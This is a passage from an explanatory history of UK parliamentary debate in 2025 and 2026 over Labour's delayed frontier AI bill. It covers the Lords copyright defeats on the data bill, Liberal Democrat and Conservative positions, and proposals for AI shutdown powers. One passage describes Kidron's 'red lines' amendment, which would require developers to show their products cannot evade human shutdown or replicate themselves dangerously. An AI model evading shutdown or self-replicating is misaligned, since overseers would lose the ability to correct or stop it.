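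Three Conservatives in the discussion disagreed about the promised bill. Markham wanted it quickly. Lord Holmes wanted a law "much broader than what is currently planned", with an AI authority and an AI officer in each business. Lord Vaizey, a former technology minister, replied that "legislation is the last thing we need" and urged the government to concentrate on delivering the plan. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, spent much of his time on public investment and copyright and did not ask about the frontier bill.

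### February 2025: ministers refine their proposals and sources blame Trump

On 10 February 2025, Viscount Camrose made the clearest Conservative complaint of the period. As AI minister in March 2024, he had told peers that legislating too soon could do harm. In opposition, he said that Labour kept promising an AI bill while saying "very little about what it will do", and that the uncertainty was causing problems for AI laboratories, their customers, copyright holders and campaign groups. He asked Vallance for some reassurance that there was "actually a plan" (Hansard).

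Camrose was criticising the government's vagueness without committing himself to supporting the law. If Vallance had announced that there would be no bill, he would have removed most of the uncertainty Camrose complained about. But Camrose was still attacking the delay from the Conservative front bench, so the party did not ignore the subject. In the same exchange, however, the Conservative backbencher Lord Ranger reported that small British AI firms felt that talk of regulation and safety was drowning out their success stories.

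Vallance agreed with Camrose that the matter was "urgent" and said that ministers were refining their proposals. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, then asked which areas of AI lacked rules. Vallance answered that existing regulators and a data bill then before Parliament covered the other areas, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area". The government was therefore admitting that the only real gap in the law was the one its postponed bill was meant to fill. None of the Conservatives who spoke afterwards pursued the point.

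The next day Vallance appeared before the Commons science committee. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member, worried that ministers were trying to regulate AI technology when they should regulate its uses. "You do not regulate a wheel; you regulate the car", he said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025). His argument, which is close to the reasoning in Sunak's white paper, implies an objection to the promised bill, because the bill would have put duties on the developers of models whatever people later used them for. Wrigley was speaking for himself, but his remark shows that doubts about a frontier law were not confined to Conservatives.

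Vallance told MPs that month that "there is no bill at the moment", according to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align* (2025), which made the postponement public on 24 February. Three Labour sources said that the bill would not reach Parliament before the summer. A senior one described it as "properly in the background". Another said that officials had prepared a version months earlier. This source blamed the delay on Trump's election and said that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

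The circumstances fit this explanation well. Trump had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and at a summit in Paris that month the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's plans for regulation. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries endorsed. A law that forced American companies to hand over their models would have annoyed an administration whose goodwill ministers badly wanted.

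This account calls for caution because its sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether a draft existed. Kyle had also made his strongest public case for the bill on 3 December, four weeks after Trump won. Either ministers changed their minds some time after the US election, or Kyle was promising MPs a bill that his colleagues already doubted. The sources also described two separate motives, fear of Washington and fear of driving away AI companies. The first was new in 2025, but the second would have existed under any president, and Griffith had expressed it the previous summer.

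No minister gave the American explanation in public. A government spokesperson told the Guardian that the government remained committed to legislation, was engaging "extensively to refine our proposals", and would consult in due course so that the law could keep up with a fast-changing technology. These reasons do not contradict what the sources said. But a government could give them at any time about almost any technology bill, and critics could not learn from them what would have to happen before ministers acted.

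### March 2025: Onwurah's warning and the return of Holmes's bill

The criticism that followed came mainly from Onwurah, a Labour committee chair, and from a Conservative peer whose front bench did not share his plans. In late 2024 Onwurah had believed the bill was "coming soon". In March she said she was worried about it, and that her committee had asked Vallance whether its absence was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's attacks on European regulation, as Jackson reported. The department repeated that it was refining its proposals and would consult in due course.

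Onwurah's warning was awkward for ministers because she chaired the committee that examined Kyle's department and had worked with him in opposition on some of its policies. But the committee had raised the bill in general sessions with ministers. Its notice for the February hearing, *Work of the Science Minister*, called it a "non-inquiry session", meaning that it was not part of an investigation that would end in a report. The committee was running an inquiry into how social media algorithms spread misinformation, but neither its records of the two ministerial hearings nor the coverage of Onwurah's warning mentions an inquiry or report on the missing bill. Without a report, the government had no recommendations on the delay to answer formally.

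Holmes reintroduced his private member's bill on 4 March with the same text as in 2023, according to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*. He was blunter about the reason for the delay than anyone on his party's front bench. In a statement quoted by Lewis Silkin, another law firm, he said that ministers seemed to have changed course and were now "siding instead with the US and Big Tech".

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no stage after first reading in that session. Unlike Holmes's first attempt, the bill did not get a debate on principle, where the Labour and Conservative front benches would have had to restate their positions.

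Holmes kept pressing for legislation in other ways. That month he published a report in favour of a law covering every sector, and he also questioned ministers in the Lords. In May he told a business conference that having to choose between innovation and regulation was "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*), directly rejecting the argument of Griffith, a fellow Conservative. He was still asking for a bill in June 2026 (Hansard).

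### April to June 2025: a later and wider bill

On 29 April Holmes asked whether the government would legislate that year. Vallance promised a consultation "later this year" and gave new details about the law, saying it would leave existing uses of AI to existing regulators and deal with "artificial general intelligence and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI" (Hansard, 29 April 2025). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

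Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, concluded that the government was reserving the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected. This may be slightly too strong, because "cutting-edge AI" could include the models that companies were about to release. But the emphasis had moved since December, when Kyle argued that the power of the technology already emerging made a law necessary. If the law was mainly for systems that did not yet exist, it was less urgent.

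Camrose's question was the third from the Conservative front bench, counting Markham's in January. He noted that ministers said they remained committed to legislation, called the uncertainty "a real challenge" for industry, and asked about the bill's scope, timing and purpose. Vallance answered only the question about scope. Camrose did not mention the reports about Trump. The Liberal Democrats came closer to that subject when Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was going backwards after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, and Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had objected to. Vallance offered to write to her.

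Lord Lansley, a Conservative former cabinet minister, suggested that ministers could act without an AI bill. He asked whether they would use their powers under a separate product safety bill to require products to follow an international standard for managing AI. Vallance was receptive and said standards were critical. Such a standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so it would have done little to guarantee government testers access to an unreleased model.

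The government also kept postponing its consultation on the bill. In January it had said it would publish one "shortly", as SCL reported. In February and March the consultation was due "in due course", and in April "later this year". By the end of June Vallance said only that he would "hope to" launch it by the end of the year, according to Hansard's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Labour had chosen to consult before introducing the bill, though it was not required to, so each postponement delayed the bill as well.

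On 7 June, The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported a much longer delay. Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill covering both AI safety and copyright. Unnamed sources said it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several of them thought might take place in May 2026. The wider scope was already public policy, since Kyle had told the Commons in May that a comprehensive bill was the right place to settle AI and copyright. A government source said that ministers hoped to use the bill to "find a solution on copyright", and that this work would begin in earnest once the data bill had passed.

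Kyle had argued the opposite in December, six months earlier, when he told the science committee that he did not want AI legislation that tried "to name every possible use" and became bogged down in over-regulation. The narrow bill had been attractive because it might pass quickly and because, by his own account, it would change only the legal force of the rules. Adding copyright tied it to a dispute ministers were already having with the House of Lords. There was a reasonable case for settling both questions in one law, since the same companies were involved. But combining them meant that testing of frontier models, which ministers had once thought urgent, had to wait until a much harder argument about payment and consent was settled.

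Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Guardian that Britain was positioning itself between the United States and the EU, trying to protect consumers without harming innovation. The public seemed to want more protection than that. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of people thought the government should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Even the original bill, as far as anyone had described it, would not have given ministers this power. An opposition party could have used the survey to attack both the delay and the bill.

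Ministers offered only general reassurance. When asked in writing that month about the risks of leaving AI unregulated, Vallance replied that "AI is not unregulated in the UK" and pointed to laws on data protection, competition and equality, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His answer was accurate about AI in general but did not address frontier models, which he had told Lord Patel were the exception.

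On 25 June an MP finally asked in the Commons when the legislative proposals would come. Chris Bryant, a junior technology minister, replied that the government would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records, which amounted to admitting that there were none. The MP used the follow-up question to ask about licensing creative work instead of pressing him, and the domestic bill did not come up again in the exchange. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked Bryant to support an international AI safety agency, based in Britain and modelled on the body that inspects nuclear programmes. Bryant said that the government was considering it.

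### Questions, but no sign of a vote

All the Conservative complaints about the bill in these records were questions to ministers or replies to their statements, neither of which can lead to a division. Hansard for the five sittings described here, on 13 and 16 January, 10 February, 29 April and 25 June 2025, contains no vote on the delay. The Guardian's two reports of the postponement and Jackson's account of Onwurah's warning mention no opposition day or urgent question about the delay. This suggests that none took place, but only the complete order papers and division lists for the year could rule out a vote on another day.

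The Conservatives had good opportunities to ask at least an urgent question. The February report revealed that the bill had been postponed again, for an embarrassing reason, and the June report revealed a further year's delay. Peers were willing to vote against the government over AI. In the week that Kyle's wider bill became news, they backed an amendment to the data bill that would have made AI companies disclose the copyrighted material they used for training.

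## 2025: the fight over AI and copyright in the House of Lords

Between January and June 2025 the House of Lords defeated the government five times over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The same ministers were also postponing the frontier AI bill, and many of the same peers took part in both debates. Conservative peers who had only asked questions about the postponed bill voted against the government on copyright in large numbers. The dispute is therefore the closest comparison for judging how hard Parliament could have pressed ministers over frontier AI.

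### A data bill that hardly mentioned AI

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about how organisations share and use information. It set rules for digital identity checks, allowed schemes like open banking in other industries, and created a register of underground pipes and cables. Much of it came from a Conservative bill that had run out of time before the election. Viscount Camrose told peers in November 2024 that his party was "broadly supportive" (Parallel Parliament, *All 15 Viscount Camrose contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*). Lord Holmes complained that AI was "utterly absent" from it (*Amendment 59*).

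AI entered the debate partly because of a clause on research. Lord Clement-Jones agreed with Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, that the clause defined scientific research too broadly and would let companies scrape data in bulk and call it research. Ministers were also consulting on a change to copyright law that would let AI companies train their models on published work unless the owner opted out. The data bill did not change copyright law, and even Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer who opposed the government on the issue, accepted this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025). The Guardian nevertheless attributed the opt-out proposal to the bill.

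Berkeley objected that songwriters cannot sue a company if they cannot find out whether it copied their songs. Kidron wanted AI companies to disclose which works they had used. Disclosure would help copyright owners enforce existing law, so she could argue that it need not wait for the consultation.

### Five government defeats

The data bill started in the Lords, so Kidron won her first vote before MPs had considered it. She won the other four during ping-pong, the parliamentary term for the exchange of a disputed bill between the two Houses.

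| Date (2025) | What peers voted for | Result | Con. for | Lib Dem for | Crossbench for | Labour for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | AI companies to obey UK copyright law and disclose their crawlers and the works they use | 145–126 | 22 | 54 | 49 | 4 |
| 12 May | Draft disclosure regulations within 12 months | 272–125 | 156 | 53 | 39 | 7 |
| 19 May | Draft disclosure regulations within six months of a government report | 289–118 | 123 | 58 | 67 | 18 |
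| 2 June | A draft bill on disclosure within three months of that report | 242–116 | 95 | 57 | 57 | 7 |
| 4 June | Insisting on the 2 June amendment | 221–116 | 83 | 60 | 51 | 5 |

The January package would have applied British copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based, Press Gazette reported. It would also have made public who owned the crawlers that collect material from websites. Camrose did not vote, and the few Conservatives who voted all supported Kidron, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The government removed the package in a Commons committee in March. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, tried to restore it in May and lost, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*.

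On 12 May the Conservative front bench also backed a new version of the amendment, with Camrose and Lord True, the party's leader in the Lords, voting for it, according to UK Parliament. It would have required AI companies to publish information about their training material and give copyright owners a way to identify each of their works in it. Companies would also have had to name their crawlers and explain what each one was for, with financial penalties for breaking the rules. Two days later the Commons rejected the amendment in a vote of 465 MPs, with no notable Labour rebellion, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

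Ministers had invoked financial privilege, which lets the Commons reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. By convention, peers do not then insist on the amendment, but they may send back a different one. Kidron therefore had to keep rewriting hers, and she asked for less as she went on. The 19 May version left out the detailed rules on crawlers and made enforcement optional, according to its text in UK Parliament's record of the division. It won the largest majority of the five, with 18 Labour peers in favour.

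MPs rejected that version on 22 May. Peter Kyle told them it was not comprehensive enough and promised working groups and separate legislation on AI and copyright, according to Beyond the Vote. The Commons' formal reason, recorded by UK Parliament, was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds".

On 2 June Kidron asked only for a statement and a draft bill. Ministers would have had to tell MPs how much infringement was happening and publish a draft bill on disclosure for committees of both Houses to examine, all within three months of publishing a report on copyright and AI (UK Parliament). Peers who wanted the frontier bill could have made a similar demand if they had found a suitable bill to amend. Such an amendment would make ministers publish a draft for Parliament to debate, though it could not make them pass a law.

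The Commons rejected the draft bill amendment the next day by 317 votes to 185 (Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025)). The other opposition parties and independents had only about 110 MPs, so many of the 185 must have been Conservatives, unless Labour had a large rebellion. The Commons' stated reason this time was that the statement was unnecessary (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025)). MPs had not cited cost, so peers could insist on the same amendment, and they did so on 4 June (UK Parliament).

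Without Conservative votes, and if everyone else had voted the same way, Kidron would have lost the first two divisions, by three votes in January and by nine on 12 May. She would still have won the other three, the last by 138 votes to 116. Labour might have brought in more peers if those divisions had looked close. Even so, the Liberal Democrats, crossbenchers and smaller groups had enough votes to threaten the government over AI without much help from the official opposition.

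### Why the Lords gave way

On 4 June Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, warned peers about "double insistence" (Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025)). If each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative, the whole bill can fall. Peers would then have lost measures most of them wanted, including help for bereaved parents seeking their children's data and new offences covering deepfake intimate images. Berkeley replied that nobody wanted to defeat the bill and that Kidron had called this vote her last stand.

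The Commons insisted on its position on 10 June but offered some changes, which kept the bill from failing. Berkeley tried again the next day with an amendment that would have made AI companies publicly identify the copyrighted works they had trained on, unless they had a licence from the owner. Clement-Jones promised that the Liberal Democrats would support him "to the hilt", according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025).

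The Conservative front bench would not vote with Berkeley. Camrose blamed the government for the dispute but said that his party wanted to avoid long disagreements between the Houses. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative who planned to vote with Berkeley anyway, said that the party was whipping its peers on the principle that they should not challenge the Commons "over and again". The division lists fit his account. Camrose and True voted for Kidron's amendment on 12 May, but neither appears among her supporters in the three later votes, as Conservative support kept falling.

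Jones told peers that the government's position would be the same the next time the bill came back. Kidron had already decided not to vote again. Berkeley withdrew his amendment without a division, partly because he did not want to put Labour peers who felt torn through another vote. He also thought the Lords had made its point and should now act "with dignity". The bill became law on 19 June (Vaz, 2025).

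Peers could have kept voting, at the risk of losing the bill. They stopped because they wanted the rest of it to pass and because many of them thought an unelected House should eventually give way. A Lords campaign for frontier rules would have faced the same limit, but it could still have delayed ministers by several weeks and made them offer a concession.

### What Kidron had that critics of the missing bill lacked

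Kidron was amending a bill the government wanted to pass, so each government defeat delayed measures that businesses were waiting for and took up parliamentary time. Kennedy, the government's chief whip in the Lords, complained that the last four rounds had taken nine and a half hours. Ministers faced no comparable losses when they postponed the frontier bill.

Kidron also had an organised industry behind her. She told peers that more than 400 creators had signed a letter to the prime minister, including Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and Tom Stoppard. The PPA, a publishers' trade body, explained the procedure to its members and backed the campaign. Kidron valued the creative industries at £120 billion, according to Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans*, and said they employed 2.4 million people. A novelist knows what she has lost when a company copies her book.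 The people who might benefit from testing frontier models include almost everyone, but they are much harder to organise because few would ever know that a test had protected them.

Disclosure was also a specific demand that fitted into one clause. A critic of the delay to the frontier bill would have had to choose a threshold for the models it covered and decide what should happen when a model failed a test, and ministers had settled neither question. The government also had no majority in the Lords, where Kidron sat, although MPs overturned her amendments within days.

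Some of Kidron's supporters did not want AI regulation in general. Lord Vaizey, the Conservative who had told peers in January that legislation was "the last thing we need", voted with her in all four divisions in May and June. A peer could regard disclosure as a way to protect property and still think that an AI bill would harm the industry, so Kidron could win over Conservatives who might have opposed a frontier testing law.

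### What the campaign won

The Act gave the government nine months to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted work in AI (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The final concessions had shortened the deadline from twelve months and added a progress statement after six. The report also had to cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad. The Act did not require AI companies to disclose anything.

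Kyle had indicated in May that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option, Computing reported. The campaign continued after the Act passed. In March 2026, about a week before the report was due, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Gibson proposed a motion opposing a broad copyright exception for AI training. It attracted 22 signatures, 14 of them from Liberal Democrats and none from Conservatives, according to UK Parliament (2026). The government gave up its preference for the opt-out that year, a considerable retreat on the proposal creators feared most, but this did not give them the disclosure rule peers had voted for.

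Because of the campaign, ministers also had a legal deadline from June 2025 for reporting on copyright and AI, although they had none for the consultation on frontier models.

### Whether copyright held up the frontier bill

The dispute cannot explain the bill's initial delay. Ministers had missed their private Christmas deadline before Kidron won her first vote, and sources blamed the February postponement on Donald Trump's election.

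The Lords fight probably made the later delay longer. Ping-pong between the two Houses lasted only a month, but once Kyle decided to cover copyright and safety in one bill, he had a reason to wait for the copyright report, which the Act did not require until March 2026.

But it was ministers who chose to combine them. Kidron wanted an interim measure in the data bill and complained that the government's "comprehensive solution" would "take years to deliver". If ministers had accepted her amendment of 12 May, they could have dealt with disclosure through regulations and kept the frontier bill narrow, though they would still have needed to decide on the opt-out. The wider bill helped them in the Lords, where Jones could tell peers that comprehensive legislation might deliver the manifesto commitment and also help the creative industries.

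Both disputes may also have had the same cause. Parallel Parliament records that on 4 June Lord Pannick, a crossbencher, suggested ministers had handled copyright so badly because the US administration wanted to protect AI companies. A week later, the Conservative Lord Dobbs said that the government denied any contact with the White House about it. Neither peer produced direct evidence of American pressure.

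In the final debate, Camrose said in passing that it was "very disappointing" to read that the AI bill would be at least a year late. He then explained why his party would not prolong the copyright dispute.

### Attempts to put safety duties in other bills

The Conservatives had forced one vote on AI safety themselves. On 21 January 2025, a week before Kidron's first victory, Camrose proposed that AI used in automated decisions should have "due regard" for the five principles in Rishi Sunak's white paper, the first of which was safety. The Conservatives had not given those principles legal force while in office. The amendment lost by 112 votes to 79, and no Liberal Democrat voted, according to UK Parliament. The 54 Liberal Democrats who supported Kidron a week later would have been enough to carry it. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who had suggested something similar based on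 principles from the Bletchley summit, voted against it.

Camrose's amendment shows that the Conservative front bench was willing to force a vote on AI rules, but the amendment would have done little about frontier models. It covered decisions such as automated hiring and gave nobody a right to test a model before release. Other proposals for the data bill were no closer to the promised law. Kidron and three other peers wanted a code of practice on children's data that would have extended to general-purpose AI (UK Parliament). Holmes asked how the law should classify large language models, mainly for copyright purposes. On a separate bill, Clement-Jones wanted rules for AI in the workplace, or a commitment to include them in dedicated AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *46 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*).

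Members proposed much stronger measures when the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill came before Parliament. In the Commons, Alex Sobel proposed his shutdown clause with help from the campaign group ControlAI, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). In the Lords, Clement-Jones and Kidron proposed a longer version that also covered widely used AI systems. Ministers could have ordered a shutdown only if an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and this posed a catastrophic risk. They would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Companies that failed to prepare for such an order would have committed an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, according to UK Parliament.

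By August 2026, Kidron had proposed a "red lines" amendment that went further than anything ministers had described for the promised bill. It would have required the AI Security Institute to approve certain AI products before companies could offer them in Britain. Developers would have had to show that their products could not, among other things, evade human shutdown, replicate themselves dangerously, help attack critical infrastructure, or support the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

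The amendment had two weaknesses. Proving that a general-purpose model cannot do something is very hard, since testers may not have found the right prompt. The amendment also applied only to AI products that counted as "relevant digital services", and it was unclear whether chatbots counted.

Peers considered these amendments in Grand Committee, where they can debate but not vote, so Kidron could not defeat the government there as she had over copyright. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. The government's own amendment followed in October.

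## July 2025 to August 2026: protests without a vote

Members of both Houses asked for the promised bill more often in Labour's second year than in its first. The Liberal Democrats asked most often, but Labour backbenchers, independents, a bishop and several Conservative peers also asked. Ministers usually replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI at the point of use. No party appears to have forced a vote on the delay. In July 2026 the Conservative leader was still warning that Britain might regulate AI too much.

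### What the Liberal Democrats asked for

The Liberal Democrats set out their AI policy most fully in *Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a paper their conference endorsed that spring. The party wanted a single AI law covering every sector and a single lead regulator, modelled on the body that oversees fertility treatment and embryo research. The regulator would enforce binding standards for the design, testing and audit of AI systems. People seriously affected by an AI's decision would have a right to an explanation and an appeal.

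These rules would have covered frontier developers along with everyone else, but the chapter on regulation does not mention Labour's promised bill. The party wanted the AI Safety Institute to focus on ethics as well as safety, but did not ask for it to have legal powers over companies. It also opposed licensing AI, because it wanted to reduce the dominance of the largest developers and thought limiting access to a technology "does not make it safer".

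The Liberal Democrats' *Science, Innovation and Technology* motion, which endorsed the paper, criticised Labour for cancelling a supercomputer, mishandling copyright and refusing to sign the Paris declaration. It did not mention the frontier bill, although the Guardian had reported its postponement in February.

That September, Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, called for something much closer to Labour's original pledge. When Keir Starmer replaced Peter Kyle with Liz Kendall as technology secretary, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted that Kyle was leaving without having published even a consultation. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), Olney urged Kendall to introduce the bill and use it to put the AI Security Institute (AISI) on a statutory footing, with powers to deal with the most advanced systems. She had already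 asked ministers in writing when they would consult on frontier AI, but the reply described the government's work with regulators and gave no date.

Lord Clement-Jones made the same complaint to ministers on 26 January 2026, during a Lords question about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. He quoted the manifesto and asked how the government could claim to take the subject seriously "when they cannot get round even to publishing a consultation" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that regulators were already acting and that the government did not speculate about future legislation.

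Three days later he went well beyond his party's paper, telling peers he had joined an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. He also cited proposals from the campaign group ControlAI, including one to license advanced AI. His party had rejected licensing less than a year earlier, and he did not say whether it had changed its position.

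In April 2026 Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, published an AI policy paper. It focused mainly on Britain's dependence on American technology companies, which held nearly £8 billion of active government contracts, according to the party's *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* (2026). Further down, the announcement proposed a single AI regulator to enforce a statutory code of ethics and require testing for safety and bias. It did not mention Labour's broken promise or AISI. Collins and Clement-Jones had developed the policy together through the Everyday AI project, according to the Social Liberal Forum's *Getting the Tech Revolution Right* (2026), so the difference in emphasis was not simply a disagreement between MPs and peers.

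Liberal Democrats asked for AI legislation at least ten times in the period:

| Date | Who asked | Where | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | Olney | A written question, then an article | A date for the frontier consultation, then a bill with powers for AISI |
| 10 December 2025 | Collins | An independent MP's debate | A date for the AI bill |
| 26 January 2026 | Clement-Jones | A Labour peer's question | The missing consultation and draft bill |
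| 29 January 2026 | Clement-Jones | A Labour peer's debate | Binding rules on the development of AI |
| 14 and 19 May 2026 | Lord Fox, then Clement-Jones | The King's Speech debate | A reason for the bill's absence, then "comprehensive regulation" |
| 20 May 2026 | Collins | Commons questions | The AI bill |
| 4 June 2026 | Clement-Jones | A Conservative peer's debate | A law covering every sector |
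| 16 July 2026 | Clement-Jones | A Lords question | Mandatory standards, as in Australia |

Only the first four of these requests (counting Olney's two separately and leaving out Collins's) were mainly about frontier models. The others were for an AI bill in general or for the wider law the party preferred. None of them used debating time the party controlled, and there is no sign that the Liberal Democrats spent any of their three opposition days in the nearly two-year session on the promised bill.

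### The Commons debate of December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured the longest Commons discussion, a ninety-minute debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the subject. Mohamed had prepared with help from the campaign group PauseAI, and he called for a cross-party AI bill.

Thirteen backbenchers spoke, seven of them Labour, three independent, and one each from the Liberal Democrats, the Democratic Unionist Party and Plaid Cymru (Parallel Parliament, 2025). No Conservative backbencher spoke. Many of the speeches were about other effects of AI, including chatbots that discuss suicide, pirated novels, voice-cloning scams and an AI copy of a Labour MP that was shut down because it made more work for him.

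Besides Mohamed, three speakers asked for a bill: Collins, the independent Shockat Adam and Labour's Anneliese Dodds. Dodds, a former cabinet minister, made the most specific request, for compulsory advance evaluations of frontier models and more openness from companies about safety. She also doubted the government's claim that AI companies were keeping their international commitments. This was a serious objection to the delay, because the Conservative policy of February 2024 had made doubts about voluntary measures one of the conditions for legislating.

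Collins was asking for the bill, but her fellow Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley supplied an argument against it. He repeated his comparison from February 2025, that lawmakers should regulate the car and not the wheel, and warned MPs against regulating AI "into insignificance". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed his contribution and used the same distinction to defend the government's approach.

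Speaking for the Conservatives, Ben Spencer attacked the delay more directly than his party had in the Commons during Labour's first year. He quoted Labour's manifesto and said that ministers had been "completely inconsistent". Kendall had suggested to the science committee that month that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records Spencer saying that the uncertainty was damaging public trust and putting off investors. But he warned against following the European Union, called it naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules, and finished by asking how ministers would help the AI industry grow. He never asked for the bill, and the government could have ended the uncertainty he complained about by cancelling it.

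### The Lords in January 2026

Peers returned to the subject repeatedly in early 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control and called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer working with ControlAI, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on developing superintelligence.

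Parallel Parliament (2026) has the full debate on Hunt's proposal. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, supported a moratorium, as did the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, who sits outside the parties. Lord Tarassenko and Lord Patel, both crossbenchers, thought a moratorium would not work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called it highly desirable but saw little chance of one while Donald Trump was president.

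Some of the doubters still wanted domestic rules. Two peers, Tarassenko and Neville-Jones, saw the difficulty of reaching an international agreement as a reason to act in Britain. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on giving AISI a legal basis and compelling companies to open their models to it, which was very close to what Labour had promised. Neville-Jones wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report how they used AI.

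Lord Markham, the Conservative spokesman, drew the opposite conclusion. He accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but thought it would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon. If Western countries stopped alone, he argued, North Korea or a terrorist group might build it first. He wanted heavy investment in testing models and in finding a reliable "kill switch". A year earlier he had told ministers that the promised bill needed to come quickly, but this time he did not mention the bill.

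Markham's argument is much stronger against a moratorium than against the bill. A moratorium would stop Western developers from building certain systems, whereas the bill, as ministers had described it, would mostly have required them to let AISI test what they built. It would have caused little delay for a company that already shared its models with AISI, so North Korea would have gained little time. Markham might still have objected that a testing law would grow stricter later, but he did not say so.

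Lloyd told peers that AISI had tested more than thirty models and that close collaboration with the laboratories was "the best way to proceed". Viscount Camrose, also speaking for the Conservatives, had already suggested on 26 January that any regulation of superintelligence would have to be global, and had asked whether Britain was making full use of its ability to bring countries together. Both front benches were therefore discussing international co-operation, with voluntary testing at home.

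On 3 February Baroness Berger asked another question about superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to AISI's work on serious risks, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In opposition, Leong had been one of the Labour speakers who promised to legislate urgently.

Outside the chamber, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had by January backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models and a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. Foster also cited an international statement in favour of prohibition, with 800 prominent signatories and more than 100,000 others. The ControlAI list showed support well beyond the handful of peers who usually spoke on the subject. But signing it did not require members to defy their party managers, as voting in a division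 might have.

### Why ministers kept saying "point of use"

Narayan gave the fullest version of the government's answer in the December debate. Like Rishi Sunak's white paper, it relied on regulators who already knew their fields. He wanted those regulators to oversee most AI "at the point of use", because risks appear there and regulators can most easily act on them. His examples, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), included existing laws against discrimination in lending and price-fixing by algorithm.

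Leaving AI to existing regulators works well when a product has a clear purpose. A medicines regulator knows how to judge an AI system that reads scans and can compare it with other ways of making the same diagnosis. It would learn much less from a general inspection of the underlying model. A single AI regulator might also duplicate this work, as Lloyd told peers in June when one asked about legal services. In January 2026 the government wrote to nineteen regulators to ask how they would enable safe AI in their own fields.

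Regulating AI by sector works less well for general-purpose models, as Conservative ministers had admitted in 2024. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software may endanger a hospital or bank that never bought the model. Clement-Jones said in the January debate that regulators could not control the use of a system more intelligent than themselves "just sector by sector".

In 2025 Lord Vallance had accepted that frontier models were a gap in this system that the promised bill would fill. By 2026, when asked about the gap, ministers described the rest of the system, saying that regulators should oversee "most" AI at the point of use. This was consistent with the manifesto, which had promised rules only for a handful of companies, but it did not explain why there were still no rules for those companies.

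That spring, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a small group of partners and held it back from the public. According to Tarassenko, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. In a debate on 4 June, a Labour peer argued that another company might not be so careful and that risks like these began during development. According to Hansard, a Conservative answered that Anthropic's decision to send the model to AISI showed that companies had a commercial reason to take safety seriously.

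The case is good evidence that voluntary testing can work with a willing company, even for a model that worries its own developer, but it offers little evidence about unwilling companies. Tarassenko also worried that a future prime minister could close AISI overnight, because it was still a unit inside a ministry. He had prepared a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but the bill had not been drawn in the ballot for debating time.

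Near the end of the same debate, a Conservative peer asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its original approach. Lloyd repeated that AI had many applications and that regulators understood their own sectors, but she did not say what had changed since 2024. Lord Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important principle.

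### The King's Speech of May 2026

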